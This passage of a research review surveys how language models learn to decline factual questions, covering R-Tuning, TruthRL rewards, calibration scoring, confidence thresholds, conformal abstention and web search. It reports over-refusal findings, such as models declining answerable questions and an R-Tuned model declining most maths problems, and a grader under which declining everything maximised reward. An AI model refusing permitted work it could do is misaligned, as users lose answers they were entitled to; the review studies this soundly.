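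Stopping early worked because by then the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Dropping the unknown examples worked too. Gekhman and colleagues write that Meta applied the same lesson to its Llama 3 models by keeping the fine-tuning examples consistent with what the models already knew. This may be one reason the Llama 3.1 models declined so often on HalluLens, although Llama-3.3-70B declined much less.

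### Forgetting and guessing

Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to give answers it had no basis for. Their main evidence is that errors also increased on kinds of question missing from the training set. For example, learning the locations of places it hadn't known could lead the model to make errors about who founded a company. But the copies of the model in these tests answered every question, and lower accuracy alone doesn't show whether they had learned to guess or had forgotten what they knew.

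Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found a way to separate the two. They first reproduced the effect in newer models. When they fine-tuned a small Qwen 2.5 model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known well beforehand rose to 93% and then fell to 78%. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 96%.

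They then taught the model invented facts about things with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena" for a city in Greece, or codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". The realistic names caused errors about real cities such as Milan, and adding more of them caused more errors, while even a million facts about codes caused almost none. A general habit of guessing should have reduced accuracy similarly in both cases, so most of the loss seems to come from new facts interfering with similar old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, in which the words of a newly learned answer became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

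Self-distillation reduces interference without teaching the model to refuse. Kaplan and colleagues freeze a copy of the model after a short round of training on known facts, then penalise the model for moving its output probabilities away from that copy while it learns the rest. Accuracy on the old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, the fall was 1.7 points instead of 7.4. Preserving knowledge this way should prevent some false answers, but it can't help with facts the model never learned.

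*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) examines what a model says about facts it never learned. Its premise is that a model that can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar questions can still learn what sort of answer such questions get. To test this, Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, making the right answer to every unfamiliar one B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's choices moved towards an even split between B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

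They also fine-tuned the model on trivia questions with three sets of labels. When they labeled every question with its true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When they labeled the unfamiliar questions "I don't know", the model increasingly declined them. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions, the model also declined, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

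This random-label control is good evidence that training can improve how well a model chooses which questions to decline, as long as the labels track what the model doesn't know. It also reconciles the two studies of forgetting with the idea of a learned habit. Interference explains most of the model's errors on facts it used to know, and when it knows nothing, it imitates its training examples.

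### R-Tuning

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) had already turned this into a procedure, which later studies use as a standard comparison. The model first answers every training question once. If its answer matches the key, the question goes into a "certain" set, and otherwise into an "uncertain" set. Each question is then paired with the correct answer, a prompt asking whether the model is sure, and either "I am sure" or "I am unsure", depending on its set. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples in the usual way. In use, the model answers a question and then states whether it is sure, so an application can withhold the unsure answers.

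This version still trains the model on answers it doesn't know, but with a warning attached. The paper also tests a version that replaces those answers with phrases such as "It is impossible to know", so that the model declines outright. The next table shows the second version's results on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. "New topics" are subjects that had no questions in the training set.

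| | Answered | Right when answering | Original model, same questions | Original model, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained topics, 13B | 44.0% | 87.1% | 78.5% | 41.5% |
| ParaRel, new topics, 13B | 30.2% | 76.1% | 69.0% | 34.5% |
| MMLU, new topics, 13B | 48.3% | 67.3% | 62.5% | 47.6% |
| MMLU, new topics, 7B | 13.0% | 55.6% | 44.0% | 31.1% |
| MMLU, new topics, 3B | 2.4% | 24.6% | 27.3% | 25.4% |

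The fourth column is the best test of discrimination, because it holds the answers fixed. On ParaRel topics not used in training, the original 13-billion-parameter model would have correctly answered 69% of the questions that the trained model chose to answer, but only 34.5% of all questions. The trained model was therefore good at choosing which questions to answer. Treated as a two-level confidence score, its decisions to answer or decline give an AUROC of about 0.73.

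Training only made the smallest model decline more, because it had no known answers to distinguish from unknown ones. It declined almost 98% of the MMLU questions and got a quarter of the rest right, the same as random guessing among four options.

The version that states whether it is sure had less consistent results. Zhang, Diao and colleagues score it by average precision, which rises when right answers rank above wrong ones in confidence. On new ParaRel topics, it scored 13 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning with the largest model but more than 3 points lower with the middle one. Average precision also rises with accuracy, so it doesn't measure only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Another variant, which needs no answer key for its labels, samples ten answers to each question and marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure. This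 did better on ParaRel, with mixed results on MMLU.

After R-Tuning, the 13-billion-parameter model declined to answer 98% of questions about invented concepts, such as the lifespan of a creature called Leogoteo, compared with 2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Every question in the set is about something invented, so a model that declined them all would have scored higher. None of these tests sorts its questions by how rare the facts are.

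### How the labels cause over-refusal

R-Tuning also makes models decline questions they could have answered correctly, which is easiest to see on the topics used in training. The 13-billion-parameter R-Tuning model answered 44 of every 100 ParaRel questions and got 38 right. A copy with ordinary fine-tuning answered all 100 and got about 67 right. Declining therefore avoided about 28 wrong answers and lost about 28 right ones, so roughly half of the refusals were unnecessary.

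The labels probably cause the unnecessary refusals. They record which questions the original model missed, and it got only 41.5% right. Fine-tuning raised the share it could answer to 66.5%, perhaps by teaching it what form the answers take, but the labels still trained it to decline the questions it had missed before. The labels also rely on a single attempt per question, so they can mark a fact as unknown even if the model usually recalls it.

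Gekhman and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a stricter labeling rule. They replaced an answer with "I don't know" only if all 170 attempts had failed, which was the case for half of their training examples.

| | Answered | Right when answering | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers throughout | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |

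The second model declined 41 of every hundred questions, losing about 7 right answers and avoiding about 35 wrong ones. Only about a sixth of its refusals were false by this comparison, against half for R-Tuning on ParaRel. The AUROC is again about 0.73, so the stricter labels seem to have made the model more sensibly cautious rather than much better at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't. The relabelling also preserved the model's knowledge. With much longer training, the first model's accuracy fell to 38.8%, while the second was still right in 61.8% of its answers.

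Refusals can spread to other tasks even when the criterion for labelling a question "I don't know" is strict. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of R-Tuning that applies this label only if the model fails all 256 attempts at a question. They used it to train a model on factual questions, then tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, compared with 0.7% and 83.0% before training.

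The R-Tuned model may no longer have been able to solve many of the problems it declined. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions also damaged the model's ability to do mathematics. It got only 16.3% correct, probably because it had learned to give short answers without working through the problems. Either way, a user would have seen fewer false facts but lost a competent maths assistant.

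### A reward for correct answers alone

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses instead of fixed labels. A program grades the responses, and an algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The effect on refusals depends on the reward. When models are trained to reason, the reward is usually one point for a correct final answer and nothing for anything else.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this reward by training four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. They then measured how often the models declined problems that have no solution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The other models' refusal rates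 also fell, most of them to zero or close to it. Shi, Zhao and Song call this loss of refusals the hallucination tax.

Like an accuracy leaderboard, this reward favours guessing over declining, but here the score changes the model directly.

As a remedy, the team replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter solvable problems, for instance by deleting a necessary detail. One altered problem gives the average of a list of consecutive integers after one number is erased, but no longer states that the list starts at 1. The model being trained earned a point for declining an unanswerable problem and none for answering it. Declining a solvable problem still earned nothing.

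The table compares models trained with the ordinary problems and models trained with the 10% mixture.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined unanswerable word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
| Declined unanswerable factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Solved GSM8K problems | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% | 80% → 80% |
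| Solved AMC 2023 problems | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

The training made the three larger models better at telling unsolvable math problems from solvable ones. They came to decline about 80% of the unsolvable word problems and lost at most 5 points on GSM8K. The losses were larger on the harder AMC problems, perhaps because a problem the model can't solve looks much like one that has no solution. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the training problems that o3-mini had altered and found that about 13% were not valid unanswerable problems. Any that were still solvable would have taught the model to decline needlessly.

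Refusals of factual questions also rose, even though the training data contained no factual questions. But Shi and colleagues tested only questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, so their test would not have detected a model that had begun to decline every factual question.

The reward also gives little reason to expect an improvement on obscure facts. Suppose a model estimates a probability q that a question has no answer, and a probability p that its guess is right if an answer exists. Declining earns q points on average and guessing earns (1 − q) × p. If the question is about a stranger's birthday, q is zero because the stranger certainly has one, so guessing has the higher expected reward for any p above zero. Training with this reward teaches a model to recognise unanswerable questions, and Wagner found that the signal for unanswerable questions hardly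 identifies the answerable ones that a model gets wrong.

### Three rewards instead of two

Discouraging guesses about real facts requires a higher reward for refusing than for answering the same question wrongly. Kang and colleagues tried this in 2024. When they gave their model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or a refusal, it guessed on unfamiliar questions. When they raised the reward for a refusal to 0, the model declined to answer those questions. Under the second rule, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the answer has more than a 60% chance of being right.

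TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. As on AA-Omniscience, declining is therefore better whenever the chance of being right is below one half. The method uses an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same question and compares each one with the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of eight contains four refusals and four wrong answers. The average reward is −0.5, so the refusals have an advantage of +1 and the wrong answers have an advantage of −1. Training on this group therefore shifts the model towards declining.

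Wei, Yang and colleagues compare this with a two-valued reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. All eight responses in the example would then get the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them. In any group with a correct answer, refusals would get the same −1 as errors. This reward can therefore only make refusals less frequent, and they soon disappeared during training.

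Under the three-valued reward, a group discourages refusals only if its correct answers outnumber its wrong ones, which is the one-half threshold again. The paper describes every group with a correct answer as discouraging refusals under this reward too, but the formula doesn't quite support that. With one correct answer, three wrong ones and four refusals, the average reward is −0.25, so the refusals score above average. Because the group comes from the current model, the threshold moves with the model's knowledge, whereas R-Tuning's labels stay fixed.

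### TruthRL before and after

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. In the paper's best-known result, for Llama-3.1-8B with documents, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, and refusals rose from 7.7% to 24.0%. The results without documents are more relevant to fabrication from memory. The table shows these results for the same model, averaged over the four question sets.

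| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 75% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

TruthRL gave about 33 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only one fewer correct answer. R-Tuning declined almost as often as TruthRL but got 11 fewer questions right and 13 more wrong, so the difference can't come from caution. Part of it arose because fine-tuning on true answers had damaged the R-Tuning model's recall, much as in the experiments on unknown facts.

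The rest comes from better refusals. The model with the two-valued reward answered everything, so its answers can stand in for those TruthRL would have given if it never declined. As a rough estimate on that assumption, TruthRL withheld 16% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. The same comparison between R-Tuning and ordinary fine-tuning gives 0.68. The untrained model scores 0.52, hardly better than random, although this estimate is too low if the two-valued reward also helped the model recall more.

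TruthRL's 0.76 falls in the range that Yona and colleagues report for ordinary confidence scores on factual questions. A two-level score understates a graded one, so the true figure may be higher. Even so, reinforcement learning probably connected refusals to evidence the model already had, since nothing here suggests that it made the model much better at recognizing its own errors. Another result in the paper supports this. Before any training, a majority vote over several sampled responses raised the same Llama model's accuracy and refusal rate and reduced its errors.

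Qwen2.5-7B became much more cautious under the same reward. Without documents, its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6% and its wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%, and it declined more than two thirds of the questions. By the same estimate, its AUROC was about 0.73, so it separated questions it would get right from those it would get wrong about as well as Llama did. However, it lost a larger share of its correct answers.

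### Unseen questions and difficult ones

Three of the four question sets were not used in training: Natural Questions, which asks for single facts, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require the model to combine several. The table again shows results for Llama-3.1-8B answering without documents, before and after TruthRL.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Error rate when answering, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
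| CRAG | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% | 15.4% → 45.0% | 30% |
| Natural Questions | 43.9% → 43.8% | 49.2% → 30.9% | 6.9% → 25.3% | 41% |
| HotpotQA | 34.0% → 33.2% | 53.9% → 18.9% | 12.1% → 47.9% | 36% |
| MuSiQue | 10.5% → 8.2% | 64.7% → 16.0% | 24.8% → 75.8% | 66% |

The gain held on all three, and the model lost very few correct answers. Unlike R-Tuning, this training did not make the model refuse many math problems. It declined only 2.7% of GSM8K problems and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training.

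The results on MuSiQue are less encouraging. A model that applied the one-half threshold correctly would be right in at least half of its answers on any large set of questions, but this model was right in only a third of its answers on MuSiQue. It had learned to decline most of the questions but was still far too confident about the rest. Long-tail questions might cause the same overconfidence, since models also get few of them right and their wording also gives few signs of difficulty.

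The TruthRL paper doesn't sort questions by rarity, so it doesn't show whether results differ for obscure ones. Its closest test uses difficult questions from the CRAG benchmark that almost none of the tested methods could answer, even with documents. TruthRL declined 84.5% of them and answered the other 15.5% wrongly, while ordinary fine-tuning gave wrong answers to nearly all of them. False refusals can hardly occur in a set chosen this way, so the result only shows that TruthRL is willing to decline when doing so would rarely give up a correct answer.

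Larger models gained less. On CRAG with documents, TruthRL cut the wrong answers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by a third, from 27.1% to 18.2%, compared with more than half for Llama-3.1-8B. The larger model started with fewer errors, and both ended at about the same rate.

### Choosing the reward for a refusal

Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. The next table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with documents. The rewards determine the threshold.

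| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per hundred questions and only 1.1 correct ones. Raising it again to +0.5 removed 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 correct ones. The second increase mainly made the model more cautious, and the loss of correct answers is roughly what the threshold implies, since the answers it newly discourages have a 50% to 75% chance of being right.

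The paper concludes that a neutral reward is best. This result was likely from the start, because the paper's measure, correct answers minus wrong ones, is also what the neutral reward trains for. If a wrong answer loses three points instead of one, the model with the +0.5 reward scores highest, at about 3, compared with −2 for the neutral-reward model.

The grader matters at least as much as these reward values. When the team graded responses with fixed rules instead of a language model, the trained model declined nearly every question and got almost none right. The rules probably rejected many correct answers that were worded differently from the key. If most answers earn −1 whatever the model knows, it earns the most reward by declining.

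Training on fixed data also worked badly. When the team trained on the same questions with DPO, which learns from stored pairs of better and worse responses, the model still gave wrong answers to 43.7% of CRAG questions. Collecting new pairs after each round brought the rate down to 29.5% in the third round, but it rose to 33.9% in the fourth. Like R-Tuning's labels, stored pairs reflect what the model knew when they were collected.

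### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model can also learn to answer every question and give an honest probability that each answer is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) adds a proper scoring rule to the usual reward for correct answers. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true chance of being right gives the best expected score. The standard example is the Brier score, which gives a penalty of (c − 1)² for a correct answer with stated confidence c, and c² for a wrong one. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.49 for claiming 90% confidence and 0.24 for claiming 40%.

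Such a rule rewards a model for distinguishing answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong, as well as for calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has an average penalty of 0.24. If it could divide its answers into a half that is right 90% of the time and a half that is right 30% of the time, and stated those confidences, the penalty would fall to 0.15 with the same accuracy. The rule therefore encourages a model to look for evidence about each answer, whereas TruthRL's reward depends only on whether the chance of being right is above or below one half.

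Stated confidence also lets whoever uses the model choose the threshold. But the model still answers. Asked for a stranger's birthday, it can name 3 July with 1% confidence and incur almost no penalty, and the false date reaches the user unless something withholds it. Wei, Yang and colleagues give this as a reason to train the refusal itself.

Damani and colleagues report that their method improved calibration without reducing accuracy. Calibration also improved on kinds of tasks that were not in the training data, but the remaining calibration error on those tasks was often large. The trained models could also still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. If a model gives one birthday for a person with 80% confidence and, when asked again, gives a different one with 80% confidence, at least one answer must be wrong, yet both would pass a 75% confidence threshold.

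## Confidence thresholds and web search at the moment of answering

Most companies that use someone else's model can't change its weights through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They can still control how often it declines to answer by using a separate program that substitutes "I don't know" for every answer whose confidence score is below a threshold.

### Where a confidence score comes from

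The confidence score that takes the least compute uses the token probabilities that a model already calculates as it writes. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. The product shrinks with every extra token, which makes long answers look doubtful. Some versions therefore use a per-token average instead.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) points out that token probabilities mix uncertainty about an answer's meaning with uncertainty about its wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on answers that mean Paris but split it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The city is Paris", so each version looks unlikely.

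Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is. It can state a percentage, or it can judge whether its own answer is true, with the probability it gives to the word "True" serving as the score, called P(True). Stated percentages tend to be too high, as they were on SimpleQA. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models decline when the documents they receive are flawed, found that over 73% of responses came with the maximum confidence, although accuracy was only 40% to 69%. A threshold can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones when so many have the same score.

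A program can estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and checking how often the answers match. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities or require the model to rate its own confidence. It would have caught DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

Semantic entropy measures this agreement by meaning. A small language model compares the sampled answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. In the simple version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, p_k is the share of answers in group k, and

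semantic entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven give one date, two give another and one gives a third, it is about 0.80 (with natural logarithms). If all ten differ, it is 2.30. Other versions weight each answer by its token probability. The method requires generating ten answers for every question and comparing them.

### Ten questions and two thresholds

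Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets five right, and receives these scores:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Answer | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The next table shows what users would see with no threshold and with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7.

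| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 29% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 40% | 20% |

A threshold of 0.5 removes three wrong answers without removing any right ones. Raising it to 0.7 removes one more wrong answer and one right one, which is worthwhile only if a false answer does more harm than a correct answer does good. Removing the last wrong answer, on question 3, would require a threshold above 0.88, and the system would then answer only two of the ten questions.

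The right answer has the higher score in 21 of the 25 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.84, near the top of the usual range for factual questions.

### Testing the scores on HalluLens

Agnimo and colleagues measured how well 46 such scores detect errors on the HalluLens tasks, using Mistral-7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The table gives the AUROC of five scores, averaged over the three models, with response length as a baseline. Claim-conditioned probability is a token-based score that depends on whether the other tokens the model might have chosen would have changed the meaning. Semantic density measures how similar sampled answers are in meaning instead of sorting them into groups.

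| | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | Invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Semantic density | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| P(True) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Response length | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

On PreciseWikiQA's short questions, most confidence scores help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Semantic density ties for the best result. The probability of a single answer does slightly better than semantic entropy, which requires ten samples. P(True), which uses the model's own judgment of whether its answer is correct, does no better than chance, though larger models may judge their answers better.

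On LongWiki, no score exceeds 0.65. One reason may be that a single score has to cover a response that mixes true and false claims. The definition of an error also contributes. Agnimo and colleagues grade a response on the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports and on how close it comes to 32 supported claims, and they count a combined score below 0.5 as an error. A response with ten claims, all correct, scores 0.48 and counts as an error, although a confidence score would not be expected to flag it.

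The results for invented names are of little practical use, though they look respectable. They show how well a score separates responses that accept the name from responses that decline, a distinction anyone can make by reading them. Response length alone separates the two nearly as well as the best score. A useful filter would need to separate a fabricated description of an invented plant from a correct description of a real one, and this test doesn't include real plants.

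A score that works well on one task may also fail on another. For a given model, the rankings of the 46 scores on different tasks were almost uncorrelated (0.09 to 0.13), while the rankings for different models on PreciseWikiQA had a correlation of 0.66. A company therefore has to test a score on the kind of question its users ask, including when the score comes from a classifier on the model's internal activations.

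A good confidence score helps less when few of a model's answers are right. Mistral-7B correctly answered only 14% of the PreciseWikiQA questions it attempted, and semantic density had an AUROC of 0.79 for separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that keeps half of the right answers would reduce the error rate among the answers given from 86% to about 61%. For a model that starts with half its answers right, the same method would reduce it from 50% to about 20%. Long-tail questions resemble Mistral's case, so a filter that makes answers about popular subjects fairly reliable can still pass mostly fabrications about obscure ones.

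### Setting the threshold from sample data

A raw score of 0.7 seldom means a 70% chance of being right, so conformal abstention sets the threshold using a sample of questions with known answers. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) generate several answers to each sample question and ask the model itself which ones match. The answer with the most matches becomes the response, and its number of matches is the score.

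The user then chooses a limit α on the share of all questions that the system may answer wrongly. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers in the sample + 1) / (sample size + 1) ≤ α

The lowest such threshold also gives the fewest refusals. With 999 sample questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold can let through at most 49 wrong answers. The added 1 is a safety margin, which matters more in small samples. If the ten questions above were the sample and the limit were 20%, only one wrong answer could pass, so the threshold would be just above 0.63. With a limit of 10%, none could pass, and the system would answer only the two questions that scored above 0.88.

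The method guarantees that the chance of a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, on average over the samples someone might have drawn. This holds however good the score is, but a poor score makes the system decline more often. In tests with an early Gemini Pro model, the error rate stayed within the limit. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, the system declined about as often with agreement as the score as it did with token probability. On longer answers, it declined less often with agreement.

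However, the limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that declines 90% of questions and answers 5% wrongly meets a 5% limit, even though half of its answers are false.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, bound the error rate when answering instead. They fix the share of questions to answer and then use Bayes' rule:

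share of answers that are right = share of right answers kept × original accuracy / share of questions answered

If a model would get 40% of questions right but answers only half of the questions and keeps 80% of its right answers, then 64% of the answers it gives are right. The formula treats accuracy in the sample as the true accuracy, so the bound is only approximate when the sample is small. Across six data sets, the method's answers were right 75% of the time on average, so users would still get one false answer in four.

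### When real questions are rarer than the sample

All these guarantees assume that the new question is exchangeable with the sample. Roughly, this means that if the new question were mixed in with the sample, each question would be equally likely to be the new one. If users' questions are more obscure than those in the sample, the assumption is false.

For example, suppose that 80% of the sample questions are about popular subjects and 20% are about obscure ones. At the chosen threshold, the system wrongly answers 2% of the popular questions and 17% of the obscure ones, for an overall error rate of 5%. If 60% of users' questions are about obscure subjects, the overall error rate rises to 11%. The method has still worked as designed, because its guarantee applies only to the sample's mixture of questions. Even with that mixture, someone who asks only about obscure subjects gets a wrong answer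 17% of the time.

The error rate doesn't have to rise on obscure questions, because the system will decline most of them if the scores fall steeply enough. It may even make fewer errors than on popular ones. Whether this happens depends on how often the model is confidently wrong about rare facts, and the guarantee doesn't protect against those errors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can't detect a wrong answer that the model is completely sure of.

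Using a sample of obscure questions would restore the guarantee for those questions, but the model would refuse more often. Such a sample is also expensive to build, and a company can't always predict what people will ask.

### Telling the model to decline

The simplest method is to instruct the model to decline when unsure, with or without a stated penalty for errors. This requires no score, but it relies on the model to detect its own uncertainty. DeepSeek-V3 fabricated Kalai's birthday despite having such an instruction.

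Instructions to decline work better when the prompt itself shows that something is missing. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions with accompanying text. Ten were answerable. In the other 40, the text lacked the answer, contained two conflicting answers, or came with pressure to answer confidently anyway. Without an instruction, the models gave unsupported answers to 30% to 50% of all the questions. An instruction to decline when the evidence was insufficient cut this rate to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and to 6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions. With so few questions, the true rate of false refusals could be anywhere from close to zero to above 40%.

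Hintsanen also tested a confidence threshold on its own. The score averaged the agreement among three answers, the similarity of the answers when the question was reworded, and the share of the answer's words that appeared in the supplied text. The threshold caused no false refusals, but the models still gave unsupported answers to 18% to 24% of the questions. It failed mainly on conflicting sources, where it let through seven of ten answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The models picked one source and consistently repeated its answer, so the score was high.

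Combining the instruction and the filter gave GPT-3.5 Turbo its best result, 4%. For the other two models, the instruction alone removed every unsupported answer.

Giving a model the option to decline can also lead it to decline for reasons other than not knowing the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added an "Unknown" option to multiple-choice questions. In one test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it 38.6% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 54.1%. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have answered about 58% of the declined questions correctly without that option.

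The paper concludes that the extra option itself triggers the refusals. That probably isn't the complete explanation, because the model's error rate on the questions it answered also fell, from about 24% to 12%, and random refusals wouldn't have lowered it. In half of the test conditions for this model, the option lowered accuracy by less than three points. But the size of the loss in the worst case shows how much a small change to a prompt can alter a refusal rate.

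### What search adds

Thresholds and instructions can only replace a wrong answer with a refusal, while a search engine can replace either with a right answer because the model no longer depends on what it retained from training. For short questions with documented answers, search works far better than any method of declining. According to Fan and colleagues, a search version of GPT-4o reached 90% accuracy on SimpleQA, and GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1%. About 3% of the questions are faulty, so there is little left to gain.

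Longer answers are harder to get right. In HalluHard, models answer a question and two follow-ups about legal cases, research, medical guidelines or programming. They must cite a source for each factual claim, and a judge retrieves the full text of the source. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge looks for non-existent packages and functions instead, and scores each response as a whole rather than each claim. The table shows hallucination rates without and with search.

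| | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% → 33.0% | 84.0% → 29.6% | 85.6% → 29.2% | 25.7% → 29.0% | 60.0% → 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% → 35.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% | 74.0% → 48.8% | 32.2% → 15.8% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate, almost entirely by reducing errors on research and medical questions. Its errors on programming questions rose slightly, and GPT-5.2 did no better on legal cases with search than without it.

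For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separate errors in the reference from errors in the content. With search, the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. So even with search, at least 22% of its claims cited a real source that didn't support them. GPT-5.2's reference errors fell by a similar proportion, from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content errors fell much less, from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues think this is because GPT-5.2 cites research papers more often, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open, while Claude relies more on encyclopedias.

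An unsupported claim may be true and merely have the wrong citation, so these rates overstate how often users get false information. The judge also makes mistakes. In a check of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators on 97% of references but only 88% of content. The rates still show that search replaces many invented sources with real ones that the model misreports, which is harder for a reader to notice because the link works.

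### Declining with documents in hand

A search for an obscure fact may return nothing useful, pages about something similar, or pages that contradict each other. The model then has to decide whether to answer from those results, much as it would have to decide whether to answer from memory without a search.

To test this, Muhamed and colleagues took 100 questions that all the leading models in their study had answered correctly from a Wikipedia passage. Language models then altered the question or the passage, following one of 176 recipes. In one example, the question "When did the East India Company take control of India?" became "When did the company take control of India?", and the passage gained a sentence about the Dutch East India Company. Four models had to approve each alteration. Some alterations were mild enough that the model should still answer, and the rest made the question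 impossible to answer. A second set used questions with several documents.

The prompt instructed each model to answer or give a code for its reason for declining. The table shows the average rate, across models, of answering when they should have declined.

| Flaw | One document | Several documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question or text | 50% | 32% |
| Contradictory facts | 12% | 44% |
| Missing information | 12% | 57% |
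| False premise in the question | 4% | 12% |
| Wrong level of detail | 6% | 53% |
| Request for an opinion or prediction | 10% | 33% |

With one document, the models recognised most flaws except ambiguity. With several, they answered more than half of the questions that lacked the necessary information. This second case is most like a failed search for an obscure fact, because related documents supply plenty of material for a plausible answer.

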